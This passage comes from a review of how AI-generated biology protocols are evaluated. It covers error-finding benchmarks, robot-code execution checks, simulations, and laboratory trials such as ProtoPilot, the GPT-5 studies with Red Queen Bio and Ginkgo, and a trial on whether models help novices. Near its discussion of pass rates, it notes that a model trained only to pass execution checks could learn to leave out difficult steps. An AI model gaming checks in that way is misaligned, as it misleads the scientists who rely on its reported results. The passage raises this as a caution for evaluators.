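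Guessing explains part of the difference in scores. A person who knows the answer to 38% of questions and guesses the rest from four options would score about 54% (38% + 62%/4). The remaining gap to 80% most likely comes from the clues in ProtocolQA. Its questions describe a disappointing result, which narrows the search, and the listed answers point to particular steps. In BioLP-bench, the harmless changes make the error harder to find because they give the model plausible wrong answers to choose.

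The scores of other models from 2024 suggest that the tests also measure somewhat different skills. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7%. The gap between the models would probably be smaller if BioLP-bench were just a harder version of ProtocolQA.

Matching experts also means somewhat different things on the two tests, because the experts for BioLP-bench were graduate students, while those for ProtocolQA had doctorate-level training. More experienced biologists might have scored well above 38% on BioLP-bench.

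Li and colleagues report that newer models score 83% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 86% (LabCompiler) on ProtocolQA's 108 public questions. With so few questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so neither score is clearly above the experts' 79%. The test is no longer much use for comparing strong models, and its questions have been public long enough to have entered training data.

The gap between formats remains. On the errors that Li and colleagues planted themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right type of error 62% of the time on average, and its repair score was only 43. These scores aren't directly comparable with multiple-choice accuracy, but they show that 83% on ProtocolQA is a poor guide to how often a model can correct a protocol without a list of answers.

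The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives BioLP-bench scores between 12.5% and 25.0% for four open models. LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* lists 37.0% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, about what o1-preview and the experts scored in 2024. Grok 4.1 is from late 2025, so today's leading models may do considerably better.

### Free answers and unpublished protocols

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaces ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions with 125 free-response ones, called ProtocolQA2. Experts planted an error in a protocol, such as a wrong incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous failure, then described the result and asked what had caused it. Many of the protocols are longer than those in ProtocolQA, and some are provided as PDF files.

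The instructions limit the model to one error because models tend to suggest several possible changes. Without that limit, a model could score well by listing everything that might go wrong. In a 20-step protocol, naming five steps at random would include the faulty one a quarter of the time. Even with the limit, the test doesn't show how a model treats a sound protocol, because every question mentions a failure.

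Gemini 3 Pro leads Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard for ProtocolQA2 with 61.6%. According to Edison Scientific's *Edison Advances*, the leaderboard dates from March 2026, so it doesn't include the strongest current models. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page reports that GPT-5.2 scored 44.7% in a June 2026 rerun, against 41.6% in the original study. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the test seems reasonably repeatable, at least for this model.

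Models may do well on published protocols partly because they have memorized the originals. A model trained on many copies of a protocol that specifies 37 °C can flag a change to 4 °C without understanding why it matters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, which is designed to prevent this. Biologists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used, and they had to substantially change at least several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions per protocol, each describing a mistake in carrying it out, such as poor technique when breaking up a sample, and the resulting failure.

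The 80th percentile of expert scores was only 36.4%, and all the models in the August 2025 model card scored below that. The scores may be low because the questions require a lot of practical experience. Experts may also lose marks for diagnoses that would be worth checking in a real laboratory, because a failed experiment often has several plausible causes and the question's author had only one in mind.

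| Test | Form of answer | Does the question describe a failure? | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol, 83% |
| ProtocolQA2 | Free text, one error | Yes | Gemini 3 Pro, 62% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | Yes | Models below 36.4% in August 2025 |
| BioLP-bench | Free text | No | Grok 4.1 Thinking, 37% |
| *LabCompiler* | Error type and repair | No | Claude Opus 5, 65% for type and 45 for repair |
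| *BioProBench* error task | Error or no error | No | GPT-5, 68% |

### Use in safety assessments

Developers also use such tests to assess how much practical laboratory help a model could give someone without experience, which affects the safeguards they put around it. In their documents, Meta and OpenAI both use error finding for this purpose. A developer who relied on one test could misjudge a model's ability, since a model that looks expert on a multiple-choice test may look weak when it has to answer in its own words.

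A low score can reflect strict marking or questions with several reasonable answers, as may be the case with TroubleshootingBench, so it is not necessarily reassuring. Comparing the model with experts on the same questions helps because their answers are marked the same way, but the value of the comparison depends on how skilled the experts are and how much time they have. Using several test formats is safer than using one, particularly if they include unpublished protocols.

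### From planted errors to new protocols

A model that misses an incubation temperature deliberately changed to 4 °C can't be trusted to approve protocols on its own. Catching the error is weaker evidence that it can be, because errors are harder to find in a newly written protocol than in an altered one.

The rest of an altered protocol is usually sound and often helps to expose the error. If one step prepares 12 samples and the next uses reagents for eight, a reader can spot the mismatch without knowing any biology. A model that writes a protocol from scratch can make the same mistake throughout. For example, it might use 9 g of salt per 100 ml for saline and then calculate every later quantity correctly from that figure. The protocol would be consistent, but all the quantities based on that figure would be wrong.

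A new protocol can also have an unsuitable overall design even when every step is correct. For example, an experiment without a control may run exactly as written and still fail to answer the research question. None of the four error types in *LabCompiler* covers this kind of flaw. Sivakumar and colleagues come closer, because they start from changes that scientists made for real experiments, but those changes adapt a protocol to new needs and don't necessarily correct a mistake.

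Most of the tests also reveal to the model that the protocol contains an error. A scientist who asks a model to check a new protocol doesn't know how many errors it contains, if any. A model may stop looking after it finds an obvious mistake, and a test with one error per protocol can't detect this.

A more realistic test would use protocols written by models. Experts could identify the faults, correct them, and give reviewer models both versions, along with copies that contain only harmless changes. The test would also need many sound versions, because a model that raised no false alarms on 100 of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

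## Checks on whether a protocol can be executed

A reviewer model can miss an error or flag a sound step, and its verdict may change between runs. A program that checks a protocol for a particular device avoids some of these problems. Someone first has to turn the protocol into code, usually with a language model. The program can then check, for example, whether the robot's pipette can hold the volume specified in the code. This execution check needs no reference protocol, and a fixed program gives the same answer every time. But it covers only the device's requirements, which are a small part of what the experiment needs.

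### From a written step to device code

Suppose one step of a protocol is to transfer 200 µl of saline from a trough to well A1 of a plastic 96-well plate. A technician can do this without more detail, but instructions for a robot must also specify where the trough and plate stand on its work surface (the deck), which pipette to use, and when to pick up a disposable tip.

*LabCompiler*, by Li and colleagues, supplies these details after it has turned the step into the standard action "liquid transfer", with a source, a destination and a volume. At this point the saline and the well have names but no physical location. The system then looks for a device that can do the work, assigns positions on its deck and writes the code. For a common type of pipetting robot, the main part might look like this:

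```
pipette.pick_up_tip()
pipette.aspirate(200, trough["A1"])
pipette.dispense(200, plate["A1"])
pipette.drop_tip()
```

Four kinds of check can find errors in these lines:

| Check | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing bracket |
| Match with the written procedure | 20 µl instead of 200 µl |
| Device limits | More liquid than the well can hold, or two plates in the same deck position |
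| Simulation | Drawing up saline before picking up a tip |

One check can miss an error that another catches. If code moves 20 µl when the written step specifies a different volume, it can still have valid syntax, respect the device's limits and run in a simulator, because 20 µl is an ordinary volume. Only comparing the code with the written step exposes the error. Code can also follow the written step exactly and still fail, if the step puts 500 µl in a well that holds less than 400 µl.

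Written steps also leave out actions that a person would do without thinking. *BioMARS* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of *BioMARS 2.0*, gives the example of resuspending cells in 10 ml of fresh medium, which assumes that someone adds the medium first. In this system, a language model writes the robot's commands and a second module checks them against a set of rules. The checker added the missing transfer, and also corrects volumes that would overfill a container. Over 300 protocol steps, the commands were right 96.4% of the time with the checker and 92.4% without it.

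That difference matters more for a whole protocol than for a single step. If errors on different steps were independent, 64% of 12-step protocols would have every step right with the checker, compared with 39% without it.

### High quality scores and low pass rates

Errors that accumulate in this way probably explain much of the gap between quality and executability that Jiang and colleagues found in mid-2026. They tested ProtoPilot, the system whose protocols scientists had ranked first most often, and 12 others on 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology, derived from 98 trusted protocols. Each system had to write code for AlphaTool, a pipetting robot from the company MGI. The code passed only if it met three conditions:

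1. It was valid Python.
2. Its parameters agreed with the device procedure, a detailed version of the protocol for that robot.
3. The robot's software could export it, with no conflicts over deck positions, no volumes outside the pipette's range and no incompatible labware (plates, tubes and tips).

Jiang and colleagues also gave the code a quality score out of 100, based on measures such as safety and fidelity to the protocol. The table shows seven of the 13 systems.

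| System | Passed all three checks | Quality score | Fidelity to the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6% | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| LabScript-AI | 64.6% | 87.5 | 97.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.0% | 83.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 12.2% | 84.5 | 96.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 82.3 | 97.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6.1% | 84.4 | 98.2 |

The 11 general-purpose models scored between 77 and 86 on quality, but none passed more than 35% of the tasks. The quality score gives partial credit, while a single volume outside the pipette's range makes the whole script fail. The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 had the highest quality score of the general-purpose models, but Grok-4.3 passed about twice as many tasks. The best general-purpose model passed 80% of the easiest tasks, but none passed more than 21% of the hardest, as one would expect if longer procedures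 create more chances for error.

ProtoPilot came first on every measure in the study except fidelity. By these scores, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the protocols more closely, but it almost never produced code that the robot could use. A high pass rate therefore doesn't imply the closest match to the protocol, perhaps because fitting a protocol to a robot sometimes requires changing it.

Jiang and colleagues built both ProtoPilot and the benchmark, so ProtoPilot's large lead calls for some caution. ProtoPilot has a library of skills that draws on information about the robot's software, and it uses code checks to improve them. General models may have been trained on very little AlphaTool code. A fairer comparison would give them the same documentation and the same chance to correct the errors that the checks report.

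Results on other robots make it less likely that ProtoPilot works well only on AlphaTool. It passed between 85% and 91% of 34 tasks on each of four robots. On one of these, the widely used OT-2 from Opentrons, it passed 88%, compared with 32% for OpenTrons-AI, a tool built specifically for that robot.

LabScript-AI, which also turns protocols into robot code, passed 56% of tasks on the AlphaTool robot but only 9% on the Tecan EVO. A pass rate therefore measures how well a system writes code for a particular device, and we can infer little from it about the protocols.

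### How faithful valid code is

Li and colleagues measured executability and fidelity separately for *LabCompiler*. Experts divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work, such as adding a liquid and mixing it, and assigned 376 to devices and 267 to people. LabCompiler chose a suitable device or person 74.7% of the time. Its code passed the device checks for 63.3% of the units meant for devices. Two reviewer models graded how well the code preserved the experiment's actions, conditions and logic, and the average score was 53.8 out of 100.

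Li and colleagues gave a fidelity score of zero to every unit without executable code, so the overall average of 53.8 understates how closely valid code followed the experiment. If all the points came from the other 63.3% of units, those units averaged about 85 (53.8/0.633). Most of the lost fidelity therefore came from missing or invalid code, and a smaller part from valid code that departed from the experiment.

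The same calculation gives about 92 for Claude Opus 5, which produced executable code for 50.4% of the units and scored 46.4 for fidelity. LabCompiler's advantage seems to come from producing valid code more often, rather than from greater fidelity in the code that is valid. The additional units for which it produced valid code may also have been harder, which would lower its average.

A pass also means more for some devices than for others. LabCompiler can use a simulator for 37 of its 45 devices. For the other eight, including both centrifuges, it checks only whether each command has the right form and values within the permitted range. One of the centrifuges accepts any duration from one second to 24 hours, so the check would catch very few mistakes in how long the cells are spun.

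### Simulating the robots

Checking each command against device limits can't catch every physical problem, because two commands that are valid on their own may be impossible in sequence. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) test the whole sequence in a digital twin, a virtual copy of their laboratory. Ordinary software first checks that the commands have the required fields and that each robot can perform the requested action. The simulation then stops if objects collide, if a plate is missing when the robot arm reaches for it, or if a position is out of reach. The language model receives a description of the error and tries again.

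In the main test, six models from 2025 had to turn a plan for PCR, a routine method of copying DNA, into commands for several robots. GPT-5 made no errors. The other five had the robot arm insert the plate into the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and into the plate reader without first opening them. After receiving the error messages, four of the five produced a correct sequence of commands by the second or third simulation.

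The sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also passed every simulation check on its third run, but its commands did not remove the seal from the plate before the reader measured it. The robots could complete every movement, so the simulation reported no error, and a researcher had to point out the missing step. PRISM does not simulate liquids, chemistry or biology, so for the saline transfer it could confirm that an arm can deliver the plate to the pipetting robot, but not that 200 µl ends up in the well.

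Even so, the simulation can find errors that a model misses in its own work. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that ended with two plates in the same plate reader, and asked it to review its commands without any simulation. It moved one plate, corrected a new conflict that this move caused, and declared the protocol ready. The review corrected these logical conflicts but left physical ones in place. The commands still put plates into closed devices, and one plate faced the wrong way. This was one model on one difficult task, and current models may do better.

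A digital twin also takes work to build. The team had to measure the robots' joints and the room's layout, and add physical properties to the manufacturers' models. That effort makes most sense for procedures a laboratory repeats often, which is the use Hsu and colleagues have in mind.

### A second model as a check on translation

Simulation can't show whether the code matches the written procedure. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check this. One model, the parser, divides the protocol into steps for a person and steps for the instrument. Fixed rules expand the instrument's steps into commands (washing a plate four times takes 34). Another model, the validator, then checks the result against the original protocol for missing steps, wrong values and wrong order. If it finds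 an error, the parser tries again, up to three attempts in total.

Choi and colleagues tested seven parsers and three validators on 30 protocols for ELISA, a laboratory test that uses antibodies to measure a substance. They scored accuracy against expert translations, with 1 as a perfect score. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the validator, some of the weaker parsers improved greatly. GPT-4.1-mini's score, for example, rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. Accuracy hardly changed with GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the validator, because both approved faulty translations too often.

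Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also too lenient. It eventually approved about 40% of the protocols translated by the weakest parser, GPT-4.1-nano, although their average accuracy was only about 0.13 before any were rejected. Even if every rejected translation scored zero, the approved ones would average only about a third of the full score. A pass from a model is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass from a fixed rule, and an evaluator should report the two separately.

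Choi and colleagues also tried having GPT-5 write the device commands directly, and found that their fixed rules were faster and more accurate. The rules added almost no errors, so nearly all the errors came from parsing the protocol. The parser's output is therefore the best place for an evaluator with limited time to look for mistakes.

### Protocol languages with compilers

Writing the protocol in a formal language from the start can also prevent misreadings. Before anyone chooses a device, a compiler, which translates the language for a machine, can reject a protocol that breaks the language's rules.

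*Towards autonomous biology* (2026) introduces the Biology Protocol Language (BPL), from the company Bota Biosciences. In BPL, every quantity has a unit and every reagent has a stated physical form. The compiler tracks the state of each container and rejects physically impossible operations. For the saline transfer, a compiler of this kind could reject a volume of "200" with no unit, or an attempt to draw saline from a trough that nobody has filled.

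Because few existing protocols are in BPL, a language model translates them and corrects its translation until the compiler finds no errors. On 300 papers from *Nature Protocols*, the translations scored 95.1 out of 100 for fidelity to the source, so some must have departed from it even though the compiler checked them.

Strict rules can also introduce errors. If a protocol says to add "an appropriate amount" of buffer, a compiler that requires a number will reject it, and a model can pass the check by inventing one. The revised protocol looks more complete than the original, but the number may be wrong. LabCompiler's approach is safer here because it leaves an unknown value blank or asks a person.

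Other languages put more emphasis on people. Li and colleagues compare related systems and list LabOP, an open format for biological protocols, as supporting verification and workflows that combine human and machine steps. They found no reported feature in LabOP for repairing a faulty protocol. *Culsma* (2026) presents a language that a laboratory scientist can read and a machine can run. This is useful for evaluation because the scientist can check the same text that the machine will execute.

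### Valid code for a wrong experiment

An experiment can pass all of these checks and still be bound to fail. Suppose the protocol makes its saline with 9 g of salt per 100 ml, ten times too much. The code for transferring 200 µl has valid syntax, stays within the device's limits and runs in simulation. It also matches the written procedure, which contains the same mistake, so the robot would transfer 200 µl of the wrong solution. Li and colleagues give this risk as a reason to look for scientific errors before writing any code.

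An instruction to incubate *E. coli* at 4 °C instead of 37 °C would also pass the check, because one shaking incubator in LabCompiler's catalogue accepts temperatures from 4 to 50 °C. A heated shaker in the same catalogue would reject the instruction, but only because its range starts at 25 °C. It would accept 95 °C, which kills the bacteria.

Adding biological knowledge to the rules would help. Choi and colleagues suggest including the normal range of each parameter for a given type of test, and which reagents are compatible. A rule that *E. coli* should grow at about 37 °C would catch the error above, but it would also wrongly flag steps that chill the cells deliberately, unless the program took the purpose of the step into account.

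The simulator in *BenchBench-Cloning* can catch some scientific errors, because it also checks the DNA sequence of the final product.

Some failures also do not show up in the code. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups and silent failures among the practical problems in biological experiments.

### Sound protocols that fail the check

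An execution check can also reject a good protocol. In the *LabCompiler* test, experts assigned 42% of the units to people, given the devices available. A check that required full automation would fail any protocol with one such unit. In the ELISA protocols, people dilute the reagents, coat the plates and fill the troughs. These steps are normal laboratory work, but simulation and checks of device limits don't cover them, so an error in a dilution could go undetected even when all the robot's commands are valid.

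The lab may also lack the right device. An earlier example called for spinning cells at 3,000 g for five minutes. One of LabCompiler's centrifuges reaches only 2,000 g, so the step would fail on that machine, even though the step itself is correct and a more powerful centrifuge could carry it out.

Hsu and colleagues could not run their Cell Painting experiment because the laboratory had neither an automated plate washer nor a suitable microscope. Cell Painting is a method of staining cells so that a microscope can record their structure. All six models had turned the plan into commands that passed the simulation on the first attempt, and a biologist had reviewed the protocol.

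Scoring rules can make such cases look like errors. If LabCompiler gives a person a unit that the experts had assigned to a device, the unit counts as a failure, even if the person could do it well. This is reasonable for measuring automation but misleading for judging the protocol. An evaluator should record why each step failed, because the cause may be a fault in the protocol, such as a missing volume, or a fault in the translation, such as invalid code. If no suitable device is available, the protocol may need only a different laboratory.

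### What execution checks add without a reference

An execution check doesn't need a reference protocol, so it works for new experiments. Unlike most automatic tests, it also doesn't penalise a sound method for being unusual. A protocol can remove bacteria by filtering or by centrifuging, and the step passes if the equipment can do it.

Turning a protocol into code also exposes missing details, because a transfer command needs a volume, a source and a destination. A failed check usually points to a particular step, so it is more useful for revising a protocol than a low overall score.

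Checking the code against the written procedure also works without a published reference, because the program can compare the code with the newly generated protocol. This finds translation errors, such as 20 µl instead of 200 µl, but misses errors that the code copies from the protocol.

A pass rate is easy to inflate, because a script that does nothing has valid syntax, breaks no device limits and causes no collisions. A model trained only to pass these three checks could learn to leave out difficult steps, so an evaluator also has to check that every step of the protocol appears either in the code or in the instructions for people.

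Execution checks are most useful before an expert reads the protocol. Once a program has confirmed the deck positions, pipette ranges and container volumes, the expert can focus on what the program can't check, such as whether the temperature suits the cells and whether the experiment has the right controls.

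## What happens when generated protocols are run in the laboratory

Running a protocol is the most direct test of whether it works. It can expose an error that a reference, a rubric and a reviewer model all miss. For example, cells placed in saline that is ten times too strong will shrivel, even if the protocol reads well. But a successful run shows only that one protocol met one criterion, with particular people, reagents and equipment. Whether it shows more depends on the controls, the number of repeats and the difficulty of the task.

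### A single run in 2023

For *BioPlanner*, O'Donoghue and colleagues let GPT-4 search their collection of protocols and write two new ones using functions from the protocols it found. One was for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol, which protects the cells. The other was for growing an alga that lives in corals and extracting its DNA. A scientist judged both accurate and sufficient, but the team ran only the *E. coli* protocol because the laboratory had none of the alga.

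An hour after finishing it, they thawed the frozen cells and spread them on a plate of nutrient jelly. Ten hours later, bacteria had grown on the plate. A control plate without *E. coli* remained clear, so contamination probably didn't cause the growth.

O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the protocol was correct, but the test was too easy to support that conclusion. The protocol is meant for long-term storage, which an hour in the freezer doesn't test. Growth is also an easy criterion to meet. A millilitre of overnight culture typically contains about a billion cells, so even if freezing killed 99.9% of them, a tenth of a millilitre would still contain about 100,000 living cells, enough to cover a plate. Counting the living cells before and after freezing, with and without glycerol, would have shown how well the protocol protected them.

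One success is also weak evidence of how well GPT-4's other protocols work. Even if only 5% of them worked, a team that picked one at random would have a one-in-20 chance of success.

### ProtoPilot's runs

Jiang and colleagues ran a wider range of experiments with ProtoPilot, whose robot code had already done well on device checks. They began with routine operations. The robot added *E. coli* to 96 wells, and the bacteria grew in all of them while the blank wells stayed clear. It also used PCR to screen 24 bacterial colonies for a piece of DNA, and all 24 gave a product of the expected size.

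The 24 positive results come from one screening run, so they are not 24 independent tests of ProtoPilot's protocols. The caption of the published image lists a size marker and the 24 clones, but no negative control. Reagents contaminated with the target DNA could have produced the same result.

A third operation diluted a culture tenfold, 12 times in a row, and measured its cloudiness after each step. The reading was about 0.71 for the undiluted culture and 0.039 for a blank. If each dilution were perfect, the reading would be about 0.046 after two and practically the same as the blank after three. The measurements can therefore reveal mistakes only in about the first two dilutions. A mistake in a later one would have gone unnoticed unless someone had counted colonies.

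The harder experiments involved building plasmids, the small circular DNA molecules described earlier. ProtoPilot's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success:

| Experiment | Clones with a product of the right size | Sequenced clones with the right sequence | Targets with at least one correct clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard plasmids | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 2 of 2 |
| Four DNA fragments assembled from short pieces | 93 of 96 | 29 of 48 | 4 of 4 |

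The last column matters most to a scientist who needs one correct plasmid, because they can sequence several clones and discard the rest. The share of correct sequences is more informative for comparing two protocols, since both might produce at least one correct clone.

ProtoPilot also designed 16 mutants of two light-producing proteins, and sequencing confirmed 15. These are good results for multi-step work and much stronger evidence than a high rubric score. But Jiang and colleagues ran no competing protocols in the laboratory, so the results don't show whether ProtoPilot's protocols worked better than an experienced scientist's or another model's. Users also helped by answering ProtoPilot's questions about sequences, reagents and equipment before the harder experiments began.

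### Why a failed run is hard to explain

The DNA assembly failed at two points before it worked. First, copying the plasmid backbone gave an unwanted product as well as the intended one. ProtoPilot redesigned the primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine where copying starts, and the next attempt gave only the intended product, which suggests that the original primers were at fault.

The other failure is harder to explain. The team put the assembled DNA into bacteria and spread them on plates containing ampicillin, an antibiotic that should stop bacteria without the plasmid from growing. Colonies appeared even on the negative-control plate, and the sample plates were too crowded to pick single colonies. ProtoPilot attributed these problems to inactive ampicillin and too large a volume of bacteria on each plate. Its revised protocol used fresh ampicillin plates and a smaller volume.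 The control plate then stayed clear, and the samples produced separate colonies.

The revision clearly helped, but it changed both the plates and the volume. Working ampicillin should have stopped bacteria without the plasmid at either volume, so inactive ampicillin better explains the growth on the control plate. The volume may still have added to the crowding on the other plates. Testing old and fresh plates with both volumes would have separated the two causes.

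Even if the ampicillin was inactive, it isn't clear what to blame:

- The text may have failed to say that the plates had to be fresh.
- The ampicillin may have been bad when it arrived.
- An operator may have added it while the jelly was too hot, which can destroy it.
- If a machine prepared the plates, it may have dispensed too little.

An evaluator who expects a trained reader might not fault the protocol, since an experienced scientist knows that ampicillin plates expire.

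Running a protocol that is known to work alongside the new one, with the same reagents and equipment, helps narrow down the cause:

| New protocol | Known protocol | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | A fault in the new protocol, or a slip in that run |
| Fails | Fails | A problem with shared reagents, equipment or technique |
| Works | Fails | A slip in the known protocol's run, or a new protocol that copes better with poor conditions |

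Repeating both runs then helps to rule out one-off mistakes. For example, copying the DNA of the one mutant that ProtoPilot failed to produce yielded only 4.8 ng/µl, compared with 160 to 187 for the others. Another mutant with a change at the same position in the same protein gave the highest yield, so the general method was probably sound. The cause could have been a poor primer design or a pipetting error in one tube. Repeating the reaction with the same primers would have helped to show which.

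An apparent success can also be misleading. In *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, the journalist 张 (2026) describes a Google project in which an AI system designed molecules and tested them with a laboratory robot. In one screen, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but an added control showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round gave better results.

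### Company studies with GPT-5

In late 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the model proposed 44 versions of the joining reaction over five rounds. Scientists tested each one once, gave the results to GPT-5, and retested the best eight at the end. Many of the eight showed smaller effects in the retest.

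One would expect this after choosing the best of many single measurements. If none of the 44 versions made any difference, but random variation typically changed a result by a factor of about 1.4, the best of the 44 would still appear to double the yield, on average. The final measurements therefore matter more than the screening results.

In three independent experiments, the best joining reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one. Changes to the step that puts DNA into bacteria gave a 36-fold improvement, and combining the two gave a 79-fold improvement. Sequencing confirmed the clones. The joining reaction used two added proteins, and leaving out either one made it less efficient than the standard reaction. GPT-5's changes to the temperatures and timing therefore don't explain the gain alone.

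The study is good evidence that GPT-5 can improve a protocol when it is given experimental results. It doesn't show how often GPT-5 writes a working protocol on the first attempt, because the model started from a working method.

In the same study, the results depended heavily on who or what carried out the protocol. A robot produced about a tenth as many colonies as people did, but one of GPT-5's early protocols beat the standard method by similar factors in both cases, 2.39 for people and 2.13 for the robot. Comparing the robot's results for the new protocol with people's results for the standard method would have made the new protocol wrongly appear much worse.

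OpenAI's study with Ginkgo Bioworks was far larger. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 choose ingredients for making a fluorescent protein without living cells. Over six months, an automated laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in the main series of experiments. Each plate normally had four copies of each of its mixtures, along with positive and negative controls. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698.

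The published figure came from another laboratory's paper, so the two mixtures were not tested side by side. The new mixture yielded 3.04 g of protein per litre, against 2.39 g in the earlier paper. If it had yielded only 2.39 g, the cost would have been about $537 per gram, a reduction of 23% instead of 40%. Nearly half of the saving therefore depends on a difference in yield between two laboratories, and some of that difference could have come from better materials or technique. Partway through the study, Ginkgo's staff improved the cell extract and changed the DNA template, and GPT-5 received the earlier paper. It's hard to say how much of the progress came from GPT-5's choices.

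Ginkgo's staff, not GPT-5, wrote the laboratory protocols, and the model chose mixtures within fixed limits. The work covered one protein and one production system and still needed experienced operators, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Smith and colleagues tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins and detected nine of them.

Their records make some failures unusually easy to explain. Of 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, two had fundamental flaws. In one, the model converted units incorrectly, which left every well with only two sugars and none of the other ingredients it was supposed to choose, so no protein formed. Inaccurate dispensing by the machines contributed to a different problem. Early results varied by more than 40% between copies of the same mixture, and staff reduced this variation by changing the stock solutions so that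 the machines could dispense them accurately. Without those copies, a good mixture could have looked bad because of a dispensing error.

The study also allows a rare comparison between a reviewer model's scores and laboratory results. In the first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist criticised GPT-5's designs, and its scores helped decide which ones to run. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs also fell in two rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues didn't set out to test the reviewer and drew no firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on such scores.

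### BioMARS

Qiu and colleagues kept the laboratory work for *BioMARS 2.0* separate from the protocol comparison discussed earlier, so no laboratory results support the system's higher rubric scores.

In the main experiment, BioMARS chose the conditions for growing retina-like tissue from mouse stem cells. The procedure was fixed except for six factors, such as the number of cells and the amounts of three additives. Over three rounds of ten conditions, the average score rose from 0.435 to 0.923 out of 1. In the second and third rounds, BioMARS had higher averages than a standard optimisation method that also tested ten conditions per round.

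Each method went through the three rounds only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. The score measures how closely images of the tissue on day 4 resemble images of successful cultures, not whether the tissue functions like a retina. Qiu and colleagues grew every condition on three plates but based the main score on the two plates whose results correlated best. Choosing plates this way can make the results look more consistent than they were, though it doesn't necessarily raise the average.

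BioMARS also suggested six drugs that might protect the tissue from damage. Researchers tested them by hand and followed up three promising ones with three experiments each. They didn't run controls with each drug's solvent alone, so they can't rule out an effect of the solvent. This experiment tests the choice of drugs rather than the quality of a protocol.

The first version of BioMARS had a more direct comparison with manual work. Qiu and colleagues had the robot and people transfer three types of cells to fresh containers, a routine task in cell culture. Cell health did not differ significantly after 48 hours, and the robot reduced hands-on time from about 60 minutes to five to eight minutes. This is encouraging, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the results were equally good, especially in a small experiment.

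### Novices with and without a model

Most of these experiments relied on skilled staff. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without leading models from mid-2025. Participants worked on basic molecular biology tasks for eight weeks, with goals but no protocols. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know each participant's group.

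The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In cell culture, the easiest of the three, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was not quite statistically significant.

The models may still have been useful. So few people completed all three tasks that the results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. People with models also tended to get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The models probably gave modest help, much less than their test scores suggested. Hong and colleagues had chosen them partly for their results on written tests, including ProtocolQA, where a 2024 model had already matched experts.

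One explanation for the gap is that written advice can't teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models' advice was also often wrong. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial may underestimate how much current models would help. Another trial is needed to establish whether more accurate advice improves results in the lab.

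A novice may also fail with a sound protocol, or never ask the model the right question. The trial therefore measures how well people and models work together. That is the right measure for a developer who wants to know how much practical help a model gives, but it is too indirect for judging the protocol itself.

### Why published successes can overstate quality

Skilled operators can hide a protocol's errors by correcting them as they work. If a protocol says to incubate *E. coli* at 4 °C, an experienced technician may automatically set the incubator to 37 °C, and the experiment works despite the error. The technician may also fill in a missing volume, add an unstated mixing step or replace an old reagent. A single successful run by an expert can't show whether the text was complete unless the expert records every change.

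A weak protocol can also succeed because the task is easy. *E. coli*, for example, grows under a wide range of conditions, so a protocol can contain several errors and still produce bacteria. Success with a sensitive cell type would be stronger evidence that a protocol is sound, but the cause of a failure would be harder to find.

Selective publication can make generated protocols look more reliable than they are. Suppose ten teams each test one protocol from a model whose protocols work half the time. If only the successful teams publish, readers will see about five successes and no failures. Jiang and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the failed steps in their DNA assembly, which are more informative than another positive result would have been.

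### A fair laboratory trial

A fair trial would compare protocols from several sources for the same routine aims. For each aim, the organisers could include one protocol from each of two models, one from an experienced scientist, and a published one known to work. They would give all the protocols the same layout to hide who wrote them, leave any gaps unfilled, and assign the protocols to operators at random.

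The operators would follow the text literally and record every question, guess and departure. To check that they did, a few protocols would contain a planted fatal error, such as the wrong incubation temperature. If those protocols succeeded, the operators must have been correcting errors without reporting them. The results should separate protocols that worked as written from those that worked only after a repair.

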